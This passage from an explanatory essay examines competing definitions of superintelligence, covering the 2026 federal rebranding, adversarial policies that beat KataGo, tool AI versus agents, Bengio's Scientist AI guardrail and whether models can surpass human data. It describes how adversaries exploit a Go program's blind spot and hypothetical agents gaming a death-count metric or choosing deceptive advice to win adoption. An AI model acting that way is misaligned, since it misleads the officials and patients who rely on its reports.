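The United States government now uses the term far more loosely. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the instruction covers official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change any statute or impose obligations on private companies.

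The order gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that this means a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives set by people. The bail model fits because it makes predictions that influence whether people go to jail. A version that predicted worse than chance would also fit, because the definition has no performance requirement. The order cites the abilities of "today's frontier systems" to justify the change, but its definition also covers spam filters.

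Under this change in terminology, a federal document about "Super Intelligence" may now refer to almost any AI system. That doesn't support the domain view, which requires a narrow system to be far better than people. Not everyone has accepted the change. Giella reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", while Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve the new term for frontier language models at or near the "high bar" of superintelligence. Some federal web pages use both terms.

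The definition may change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose legislative language for a federal definition of "Super Intelligence". According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the proposal must cover whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of AI. Arnold & Porter note that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the statute. No text appears to have been published by 6 December 2026, when Giella still gave the order's original definition.

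### A superhuman player with a blind spot

The domain view needs a definition of "far better than people" if it is to mean more than the executive order does. Go is a good test because it has clear rules and winners, and programs have played it far above professional level for years.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarding it for winning. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It therefore learned to beat this opponent without having to become good at Go.

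Their first successful attack got KataGo to pass too early, so it lost on points under the computer rules in use. Many Go players thought this hardly counted as beating it, since human players would have scored the same board as a win for KataGo.

The next attack was much harder to dismiss. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary led KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo wrongly evaluated the ring as safe and did not defend it until it was too late to save the stones. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though ordinary amateurs could beat the adversary.

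Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play. The strategy also worked against other leading Go programs that had never played the adversary.

Attempts to fix the weakness have only partly worked. KataGo's developers added examples of the ring positions to its training, which helped against the original attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, training repeatedly against new adversaries, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new variations on the ring.

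### Is being better on average enough?

KataGo is superhuman at Go against people who play normally. But a person who knew the trick beat a similar program nearly every time, so KataGo is not better than every human without qualification. It would also fail Yudkowsky's standard, which requires that people be unable to find a better move than the machine's.

A defender of the domain view can reply that "better" has always meant better on average. Human experts have blind spots too, and one terrible blunder doesn't make a grandmaster bad at chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would add that a strange failure does not cancel out a system's other abilities. If an amateur's trick disqualifies KataGo, perhaps no imaginable system would qualify as superintelligent, including a general one. The Go result gives no reason to prefer the general view, since a general system could have similar weaknesses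 in many domains at once.

The reply is mostly right, but people usually learn from a defeat. A professional who lost a large ring of stones to this trick would watch for it in the next game. KataGo does not learn between games, so the trick keeps working until someone retrains it.

A program's average win rate also depends on its opponents. Suppose that a program wins 99.9% of ordinary games but, as in Pelrine's match, only one in 15 against people who know the trick. If one opponent in a hundred knows it, the program still wins about 99% of its games. If more than about 54% know it, the program loses more often than it wins, even though neither its skill nor anyone's ability to beat it in a normal game has changed.

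Outperforming people on average is therefore enough when nobody is choosing cases to make the system fail. Proteins do not change in response to AlphaFold's errors, so what matters is its accuracy on the proteins biologists study. A court is more like a Go match, because lawyers on both sides want a particular result. If one of them discovered that an irrelevant detail in the record lowered the bail model's estimate of flight risk, others would soon use it too. A model that had outperformed every judge on past cases could then do worse than an average judge on new ones.

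The domain view can accommodate this by specifying the conditions as well as the domain. KataGo is superintelligent at Go against opponents who play to win in the usual way, but unreliable against opponents who have studied its mistakes. This claim is more modest than "superintelligent at Go", but people can test it.

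## The view that general superintelligence needs no goals

On the third view, a machine could outperform people in nearly every field without pursuing any goals. It could predict how a virus will spread and design a drug against it, but it would act the same whether or not anyone took the drug.

Bostrom's definition allows a superintelligence without goals because it mentions only performance. Some newer definitions rule it out. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) defines artificial superintelligence as AI agents that can generally outperform humans, and *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) includes autonomous self-improvement in its definition. Such definitions make sense for writers who expect agents and want to know what the law should do about them, but they don't settle whether a machine without goals could do the same intellectual work. Defenders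 of the third view have to explain how it could, and since 2012 they have proposed several designs.

### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell when he wrote *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He declined to recommend the institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, partly because its staff seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which considers possible routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

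In Karnofsky's general account, a tool takes a fixed set of data, calculates which action would maximise some quantity, and displays that action, its likely effects, and other actions that score well. An agent makes the same calculation but carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, they can always have the system display the results instead of acting on them. Karnofsky thought this would work for a system far more intelligent than people, and that it should be the default picture of advanced AI because almost all existing software could run this way.

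Karnofsky also answered the objection that a tool needs fresh data and that collecting data is a kind of action. He replied that the tool could work with the data it has and display a proposal for collecting more. People could gradually stop reviewing the kinds of proposals they learned were safe. Another objection was that advanced AI would have to improve itself and would become an agent in the process. He saw no reason why the process could not stop after a set number of rounds and produce a better tool.

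The last objection was that rival teams would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly. Karnofsky said that even if this were true, the remedy would be security measures to stop them. This objection is about what people will choose to build, so it does not count against the possibility of a superintelligent tool.

### Comprehensive AI services

Karnofsky imagined a single very capable program. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a large collection of services could do everything a general agent would do. He starts from the way developers produce AI. They build a system for a task such as translation, test it, and release it as a product. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can gradually take these over.

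Suppose a client needs something that no existing service can do. One service collects suitable data, another trains a new system, and a third tests it. The new system then becomes a service that other clients can use. If this goes on long enough, the collection covers almost every task people can do, and it can develop services for the remaining tasks on request. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services". The services can include agents, but progress does not depend on them.

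The model also includes another route to Good's intelligence explosion. Better design services help developers build better AI, including better design services, so technology can improve faster and faster without any system rewriting itself. Drexler adds that definitions of superintelligence tend to confuse learning with competence. A finished translation system can be superb without learning anything new, because it did its learning during development.

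Developers have since usually trained one large model on a huge range of text and adapted it to many jobs, so a translation service and a tax adviser may share the same weights. This undermines the picture of thousands of separately trained specialists, but it weakens Drexler's main claim less, because a general model can still do one bounded job and stop. Drexler also warns that the services could empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent, and he says researchers need to study how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging among them.

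### Language models as simulators

In *Simulators*, a 2022 LessWrong essay, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that models such as GPT-3 are neither tools nor agents. Training rewards the model for predicting the next word of a text. To predict well, the model has to capture something about the process that produced the text. For example, the next move in a recorded chess game depends on what the player was trying to do, and the next line of an angry letter on what made its writer angry.

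A user gives the trained model some opening text. The model predicts the next word, adds it, and predicts again from the longer text. After many steps, the text may contain a character who argues, lies or makes plans. Janus calls such characters "simulacra" and compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern the movements of murderers and surgeons alike but have no aims. On this reading, goals belong to the characters, and a new opening can replace one character with another. A model trained only to predict could therefore simulate agents with almost any goals.

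The simulator reading fits GPT-3 better than it fits today's chatbots, because developers now follow prediction training with extensive reinforcement learning, which makes one character much more persistent. The distinction between simulator and character also gives little protection once the text can affect the world. If someone connects the output to a bank account, a simulated thief can steal real money. A separate problem is whether a model of human writing could simulate anyone cleverer than the writers.

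### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks imitating people is part of the danger. In the February 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it.

The design has two parts. One generates theories that might explain the available data and gives each a weight according to how plausible the data make it. The other answers questions with probabilities, averaging over the theories:

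$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, D) = \sum_{t} P(t \mid D)\, P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, t)$$

Here D is the data and t is a theory. Suppose a doctor asks whether a new drug will damage a patient's liver, and the system has three theories of how the drug works.

| Theory | Weight | Chance of damage if the theory is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1% | 0.7% |
| B | 0.2 | 5% | 1% |
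| C | 0.1 | 60% | 6% |

The answer is 7.7%. A system that relied only on the theory it considered most probable would have given the doctor a figure of 1%, and most of the difference comes from a theory that is probably false.

An ordinary language model may repeat a false claim because people often write it. The proposed Scientist AI would instead record that someone made the claim and look for the best explanation of why they did, such as that the claim is true or that the person was trying to sell something.

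Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use the system in research, and they also propose it as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. With a limit of 5%, it would stop an agent from prescribing the drug in the example, even though the drug looks safe under the leading theory.

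In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit called LawZero to develop the design, with about $30 million in initial funding. He planned to start from open-source models and demonstrate the method on a small scale, hoping that governments or companies would then fund a much larger version. Bengio and other researchers had earlier derived bounds on the probability of harm for a guardrail of this kind, and had tested them on a toy problem in which a slot machine can explode. The test supports the mathematics, but the problem is much simpler than those in a field like medicine. It gives little indication of whether the full design could match a commercial language model's abilities, let alone exceed people in most fields.

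### One request, three designs

*Tools versus agents*, a discussion of Karnofsky's proposal, gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans. One is to kill all humans, and the other is to cure every disease and make everyone young and immortal. A tool would display both plans and any sane person would reject the first, but bad options are harder to spot when the request is realistic.

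Suppose a health ministry asks an AI to reduce deaths from a mosquito-borne disease. A tool would compare bed nets, a vaccine and draining the marshes, then display the results. In a set of services, one would forecast deaths in each district, another would design a programme, and others would schedule deliveries and monitor progress. An agent with a budget would choose a programme and run it.

Now suppose that the ministry distributes nets and many villagers refuse them. The three designs leave the resulting decisions to different parties.

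| Decision | Tool | Set of services | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | The ministry, in its question | The ministry, in its instructions to each service | The ministry at first, then the agent wherever the request is vague |
| Which options to consider | Mostly the tool | Mostly the design service | The agent |
| Which option to carry out | An official | Ministry staff | The agent |
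| What to do about the refusals | An official, who may ask the tool again | Ministry staff, after the monitoring service reports them | The agent |

The agent might try advertising or offer the villagers money. It might also find that the easiest way to reduce recorded deaths is to persuade doctors to write a different cause of death on the certificate. A tool could suggest that too, but an official would have to approve it.

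The second row is a harder case for defenders of tools. If the tool leaves the vaccine off its list, officials may never consider it, so they can depend heavily on the tool even though they make the final choice.

### Searching for a plan

Yudkowsky, who had helped found the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He argued that finding a good plan already requires a powerful search over outcomes, so removing the last step, carrying out the plan, leaves most of the difficulty in place. Even a route planner uses heuristics to focus on promising routes instead of checking every one, and harder problems need much cleverer heuristics.

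His example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. Both steps required them to study the structure of the puzzle and write new software. A machine that planned better than humanity would need to be able to do similar research. A system that followed Karnofsky's instruction to "calculate which action" is best would therefore have to model the world, invent new methods and work out what the user wants.

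The display step is also complicated. If a machine reports that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check why. Its designers could require an understandable explanation, but then the machine has to choose its words by their effect on the reader. In his reply, Yudkowsky borrows a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself, which makes the prediction true and removes the disease at no cost.

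A defender of this view can accept that planning takes a powerful search but deny that the search has to take the reader's reaction into account. Drexler argues that a system can optimise advice for good results without optimising it to win acceptance. Suppose a vaccine would prevent 9,000 deaths but has a 20% chance of being adopted by the ministry's officials, while nets would prevent 5,000 and have an 80% chance. A system that ranks plans by their results if adopted would recommend the vaccine, while one that also weighs the chance of adoption would recommend the nets.

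A system that scores each plan as if someone will carry it out ranks the vaccine first. A system that scores each message by what happens after officials read it gives recommending nets 4,000 (80% of 5,000) and recommending the vaccine only 1,800 (20% of 9,000). If a lie about the vaccine would raise its chance of adoption to 90%, the lie scores 8,100, more than either honest message. The two systems may model disease equally well, but only the second uses a score that can favor deception.

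Yudkowsky was therefore right that calling a system a tool guarantees nothing. Its designers have to avoid scoring its answers by how readers react, but commercial pressure encourages them to do so, as when chatbots are trained on users' ratings. Drexler himself expects that competition may favour "perversely appealing messages". But this does not show that every powerful planner has goals. A system can search through millions of plans and still do nothing when an official throws its answer away. Other evidence, including formal arguments about coherent choice and measurements of goal-directedness, bears on whether training would tend to produce goals anyway.

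Karnofsky later became less confident in the tool approach. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had once suspected the tool-agent distinction explained why so few AI experts worried about the Singularity Institute's concerns. When he got to know the field, he found that its researchers were not using that argument. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and that neural networks were harder to inspect than he had hoped. He still thought tools had potential, but saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

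### The advantages of agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that agents will be both more intelligent than tools and more successful commercially. The commercial argument is that people want results more than advice. A passenger would rather be at the destination than get excellent directions, and a trading firm would rather have the profit than a list of good trades.

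Human approval also takes time. If it takes up half the time needed for a decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed, and if it takes up a tenth, the limit is ten times. People may also become worse at checking as machines improve. In "advanced chess", where human players work with engines, people once added a lot by choosing among the engines' suggestions. From about 2007, according to Gwern, victories increasingly came from exploiting the human players' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

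The argument about intelligence is that an agent can choose its own data, computations and actions. A toy problem shows how much the choice of data can matter. Every number between 0 and 1 is labeled "no" below a hidden cutoff and "yes" above it. A system that receives labels for random numbers needs roughly 1,000 labels to locate the cutoff to within 0.001. A system that chooses which numbers to ask about can start with the midpoint, discard the half without the cutoff, and repeat. It needs only ten labels, because halving the interval ten times divides its length by 1,024.

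Choosing computations also helps, because a system can spend longer on the hard parts of a problem. Choosing actions helped AlphaGo, because playing against itself led it to positions that were in none of the human games in its data. Gwern also argues that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can do whatever a tool does by declining to act, and does better when action helps. This assumes that the agent can learn when not to act.

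These are good reasons to expect agents to do well, but many of the choices involved affect nothing outside the computer. A system that selects its next training example or thinks longer about a hard question is not yet trying to change the world. Similarly, AlphaGo's moves in practice games affected only those games and its own training. The general argument also only compares agents with tools, so even if the best agent is better than the best tool, both could still be far better than people.

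Drexler disputes the commercial argument too. He thinks human oversight of planning adds value, and he expects competition to give organisations little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. That is plausible for decisions a board makes twice a year, but much less so for trading or cyber defence, where a delay of a few seconds can be expensive.

### From predictor to agent

People can also build an agent without training one. A short program can run any accurate predictor in the kind of loop used for language-model agents. The program uses the predictor to estimate what a skilled person pursuing a certain goal would do next, carries out that action, records the result, and repeats. The predictor may have no goal at any step, but the combined system changes course when an attempt fails, so it pursues a goal in the ordinary sense. AutoGPT, a program that appeared within weeks of GPT-4's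 release in March 2023, worked roughly like this. It often got stuck, but it showed how little extra programming an agent requires. Someone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how likely each available action is to achieve a goal and then carrying out the one most likely to succeed.

People can easily supply goals to a system that has none, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that goal-free systems will keep the world safe. But this argument begins with a predictor that has no goals, so it doesn't show that such systems are impossible. If anything, it supports the third view's claim that a system can have the intelligence without the goals.

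Whether people will build general superintelligence without goals is therefore a separate question, and at present they are building agents. Kolt points to Claude Code, Anthropic's software engineering agent, and to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's vision of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would complete weeks of work without supervision.

If this trend continues, a pure tool is unlikely to be the first general superintelligence. The trend is less of a problem for Drexler's view, because Kolt's examples of what agents do include market research, household purchases and travel arrangements, which are bounded jobs that Drexler would call services. A firm could use a hundred such agents without letting any of them set its strategy.

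### Aguirre's three-way test

If the market favours agents, getting developers to build goal-free systems instead will probably require laws. Aguirre would permit systems that do not combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, subject to safety requirements that grow with the risk. Systems that have all three would face the strictest requirements, and their developers would be liable for harm even without negligence. He would also cap the computing power used to train or run any single system.

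AlphaFold passes the test easily because it has neither autonomy nor generality. A superintelligent version of Karnofsky's tool would be general, but it could pass because people decide what to do with its answers. The ministry's agent would not pass if it could also do most other work.

Adewumi and colleagues classify systems by autonomy alone, distinguishing those that achieve set objectives, those that also adapt to changes, and those that develop their own objectives. They oppose the last kind when it operates without responsible human oversight. The ministry's agent adapts to the villagers' refusals but never replaces the objective it received, so it would not count as fully autonomous. Aguirre's test is rightly stricter here, because a capable agent can do great harm pursuing a goal that someone else gave it.

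Aguirre's test has a weakness because autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add. A regulator could approve a general model that only answers questions, and a customer could make it autonomous the same day by running it in a loop. The test would have to cover the program around the model too, and millions of people can write such programs in private. The cap on computing power is easier to enforce because it applies however people run the model. But for the same reason, it would stop anyone from training a goal-free system, such as a Scientist AI, above the limit.

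## Whether a system can surpass the people whose records it learns from

A superintelligent machine must outperform people under all three definitions, yet most modern systems learn from records that people made. The bail model learns from judges' decisions, and a language model learns mostly from human writing. If janus is right that a language model can imitate almost any character, could it imitate one cleverer than everyone who wrote its training text?

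### The sceptical argument

Sceptics answer that a system trained on human records can only recombine what people already knew. Its training score depends on how closely it matches the records, so a perfect copy of human performance would score best. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) start from the same expectation, that a model trained to match human choices can at best equal an expert, but then challenge it.

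A more careful version of the argument relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no calculation on a set of records can increase the information they carry about the world. A model trained on everything written before 1600 could not work out that Jupiter has four large moons, however long it ran, because nobody had yet pointed a telescope at the planet.

This is true, but a system can have all the information it needs and still have nearly everything left to work out. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, yet nobody knows most of those moves. The strength of the sceptical argument therefore depends on what the records describe and on whether the system has another way to check whether it is right.

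### Three kinds of record

People record what they do, what they judge to be true, and what their instruments measure.

| Kind of record | Examples | What a perfect match would produce | What limits the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human behaviour | Chess games, essays, computer code | Work like that of the people recorded | Their skill, unless the system does more than match them |
| Human judgements | Diagnoses, photograph labels, bail decisions | The answer a person would give | Errors that most of the judges share |
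| Measurements of nature | Protein structures, weather readings | The measured result | The accuracy and coverage of the measurements |

People can record a measurement without understanding it. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on photographs of the back of the eye, paired with facts about the patients. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the network could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known that the photographs showed a patient's sex. If the researchers had trained the network on doctors' guesses instead of each patient's recorded sex, it would have learned to reproduce those guesses.

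AlphaFold learned mainly from measurements. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, held about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined over decades, using X-rays and other methods. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold*, also gave the system the sequences of related proteins from other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across species are probably close in space.

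AlphaFold's developers then had a trained version predict the structures of about 350,000 more sequences, and trained the system again on its confident predictions mixed with real measurements. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold had no human skill to copy here. Its accuracy is limited instead by its data, and drops when a protein has few known relatives.

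The bail model has a lower performance limit because it learns from opinions. Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model on facts about who returned to court, but those facts are known only for defendants whom judges released. A language model's training text mixes all three kinds of record. A chemistry paper, for example, contains its author's prose, opinions about what the results mean, and a table of boiling points. Calling all of this "human text" exaggerates how much of it records human behaviour.

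### Averaging out errors

Even when the records contain only opinions, a system can beat each person who supplied them. Suppose that eleven judges each get 60% of cases right and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least six of them are right about a given case is

$$P = \sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{11-k} \approx 0.75$$

If eleven judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such judges, the figure is about 98%. If the judges always make the same errors, the majority is right 60% of the time, no better than one judge. More realistically, judges share some of their errors. If a misconception makes every judge wrong in one case out of five, the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many judges vote. Voting can also lower accuracy. On questions that each judge gets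 right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven independent judges is right about 25% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested this effect in chess. They trained language models with about 50 million weights to predict the next character in written records of games from Lichess, a free chess website. They did not give the models a board or the rules. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

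Such a model gives each possible move a probability. If it picks moves in proportion to those probabilities, it plays like a randomly chosen player from its data, and Zhang and colleagues prove that in their idealised setting it cannot beat the best of those players. But a setting called temperature lets the user favour the more probable moves. Near zero, the model almost always plays the most probable move, which works like a majority vote. If 40% of players find the right move in a position and the rest split evenly among three blunders, a model that samples in proportion plays the right move 40% of the time, while at the lowest temperature it plays that move every time. If half the players instead make the same blunder, the model makes that blunder every time at the lowest temperature.

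At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, estimated from 300 games each against Stockfish at reduced strength. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 scores about 0.95 points per game against one rated 1000, so the model with the 1000 cap was far better than everyone it had learned from. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, probably those where a single blunder decides the game.

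The model capped at 1500 showed no gain. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its training games, which is consistent with the fact that a vote cannot remove mistakes that most players share. Even where the vote helped, it raised weak play only to an ordinary level, around the 1500 rating that Lichess gives every newcomer.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect "skill denoising" and tested it with invented facts. They gave each of 100 simulated experts a 20% chance of knowing any given fact and filled the gaps with random errors. A language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Because the errors were spread over many different wrong answers, the right answer could be the most common one even when only about a fifth of the experts gave it. Abreu and colleagues point out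 that real misconceptions are rarely so scattered.

### Combining what different people know

A system can also surpass each of its sources by following the most knowledgeable one on each subject. A chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well, which hardly anyone can do. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill selection". It requires people to write more about what they know than about what they don't. In their experiment with invented facts, they could adjust how strictly each expert kept to its own subject. On the internet, lawyers write much of the text about contract law, but amateurs may well outnumber doctors in discussions of diet.

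Selection gives the system only the best human answer to each question. To go further, it has to combine facts that no single person knows all of. Abreu and colleagues also built a test of this, in which one expert knows where a fictional person was born and another knows which river runs through that town. Neither expert can say which river runs through the person's birthplace, but a model that has learned both facts might. They argue that training can favour this ability because storing the single facts and a rule for joining them is simpler than memorising every combination.

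Combining known facts can produce discoveries. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder of the fingers and toes, to unusually thick blood, while others reported that fish oil made blood thinner. Neither group of papers cited the other. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson used their findings to make a connection nobody had known about and proposed fish oil as a treatment. A small clinical trial later supported the idea for some patients.

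Testing an idea matters as much as having it, because someone who joins facts from different fields will produce many plausible hypotheses, most of them wrong, and the literature alone is often not enough to identify the right ones.

### Predicting text and writing it

In *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky rejects the first step of the sceptical argument. He argues that predicting what people write can be much harder than writing it, so human ability is not the task's upper limit.

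Multiplication is a simple example. A writer multiplies 89 by 97 and writes "8633 = 89 × 97". A model that has read only "8633 =" has to find the two factors before it can predict the rest. This is tedious but possible with small numbers. If the writer starts from two 300-digit primes, a computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product. Yudkowsky's own examples include lists of scrambled passwords followed by the originals, and scientific papers. The researchers only had to run the experiment and report what happened, while a model that has read as far as the methods has to predict the results.

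People are bad at predicting the next word of a text. In *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had people and models guess how ordinary web text continued, one word or word fragment at a time. Even fairly small versions of GPT-3 guessed better than the people, though those models were much worse at writing.

Yudkowsky is right that the objective has no human ceiling, but that doesn't mean training will bring a model close to the best possible predictions. Hard cases like the factoring example make up a tiny share of all text, so a model's uncertainty about them adds very little to its training loss. Training is likely to improve common, easier predictions first. A model's output may also understate its ability. When it continues a weak student's homework, the most accurate prediction is often the student's mistake, so a model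 that could solve the problem would still write the wrong answer. Getting its best answer takes further training or prompting.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

A system can learn without any human records when its success can be measured without a person's judgment. Go is the clearest example because the rules determine the winner.

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's network on about 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server, until it could predict the expert player's next move 57% of the time. DeepMind then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its weights so that it won more often. The improved version won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only to imitate people. DeepMind combined the improved version with search to build the system that beat Lee Sedol.

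*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without human games. It started with the rules and a network with random weights. Before each move, the program searched ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to predict the move the search had found and the game's eventual winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a much stronger successor to the Lee version that had also started from human games.

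The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. Human records had helped AlphaGo get started, but being better at imitating people no longer meant being better at Go.

People still gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, its search method and its network design. Since the rules determine which moves are good, the result does not contradict the careful version of the sceptical argument. It shows how much a machine can work out when it can play millions of games and automatically learn who won each one.

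### What reinforcement learning adds to language models

Since about 2024, developers have trained language models in a similar way on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task, a program checks the final answer or runs the code, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the model starts with everything it learned from human text. Researchers disagree about whether the training gives it new abilities or makes it use its old ones more reliably.

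Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, argued for the second answer. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each model many attempts at a problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but when the models had many attempts, sometimes as many as 1,024, the original models caught up and usually solved more problems.

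A made-up example with two problems shows how that can happen.

| | Problem A, success per attempt | Problem B, success per attempt | Average solved with one attempt | Average solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 96% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more reliable on problem A, but the model has lost a rare approach that sometimes solved problem B. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original models could already produce most of the trained models' solutions. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions could solve problems it couldn't solve before.

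Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that allowing so many attempts rewards luck. Some of the problems came from an American competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of getting a given answer right at least once. When Wen and colleagues also required the reasoning to be correct, as graded by another language model, the trained models kept their lead over the original models. This is a fair objection to the competition results, but Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern in programming, where lucky guesses almost never pass the tests. They had also checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found that the original models usually reached the answer by sound reasoning at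 least once.

Another reply was that the training had been too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model was weak, and small where it was already good.

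The two findings are compatible. A short course of training on familiar problems may mostly select among existing abilities, while longer training on unfamiliar problems can build new abilities from successes that were once very rare. AlphaGo Zero started with no abilities to select from, so reinforcement learning can clearly create them in principle. But Go has at most 361 moves per turn, while a paragraph can continue in astronomically many ways, and a model that never produces a success has nothing to learn from. All of these experiments used models that are small by today's standards.

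David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think systems will have to learn mainly from their own experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept much of the sceptical argument, writing that human data cannot contain insights people have not had yet, and that developers have used up or will soon use up most of the data that could improve a strong system. Their example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more while a computer checked its steps. Genewein and colleagues also think that training on self-generated data may overcome a shortage of good human data fairly smoothly.

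### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2026, AI systems produced proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. These proofs are the strongest evidence so far that a machine trained on human records can go beyond those records, which could not have contained the proofs because nobody had found them yet.

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the series began in May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) followed in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's proof shows that it can, at least when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid.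 Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the result passed a formal check in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

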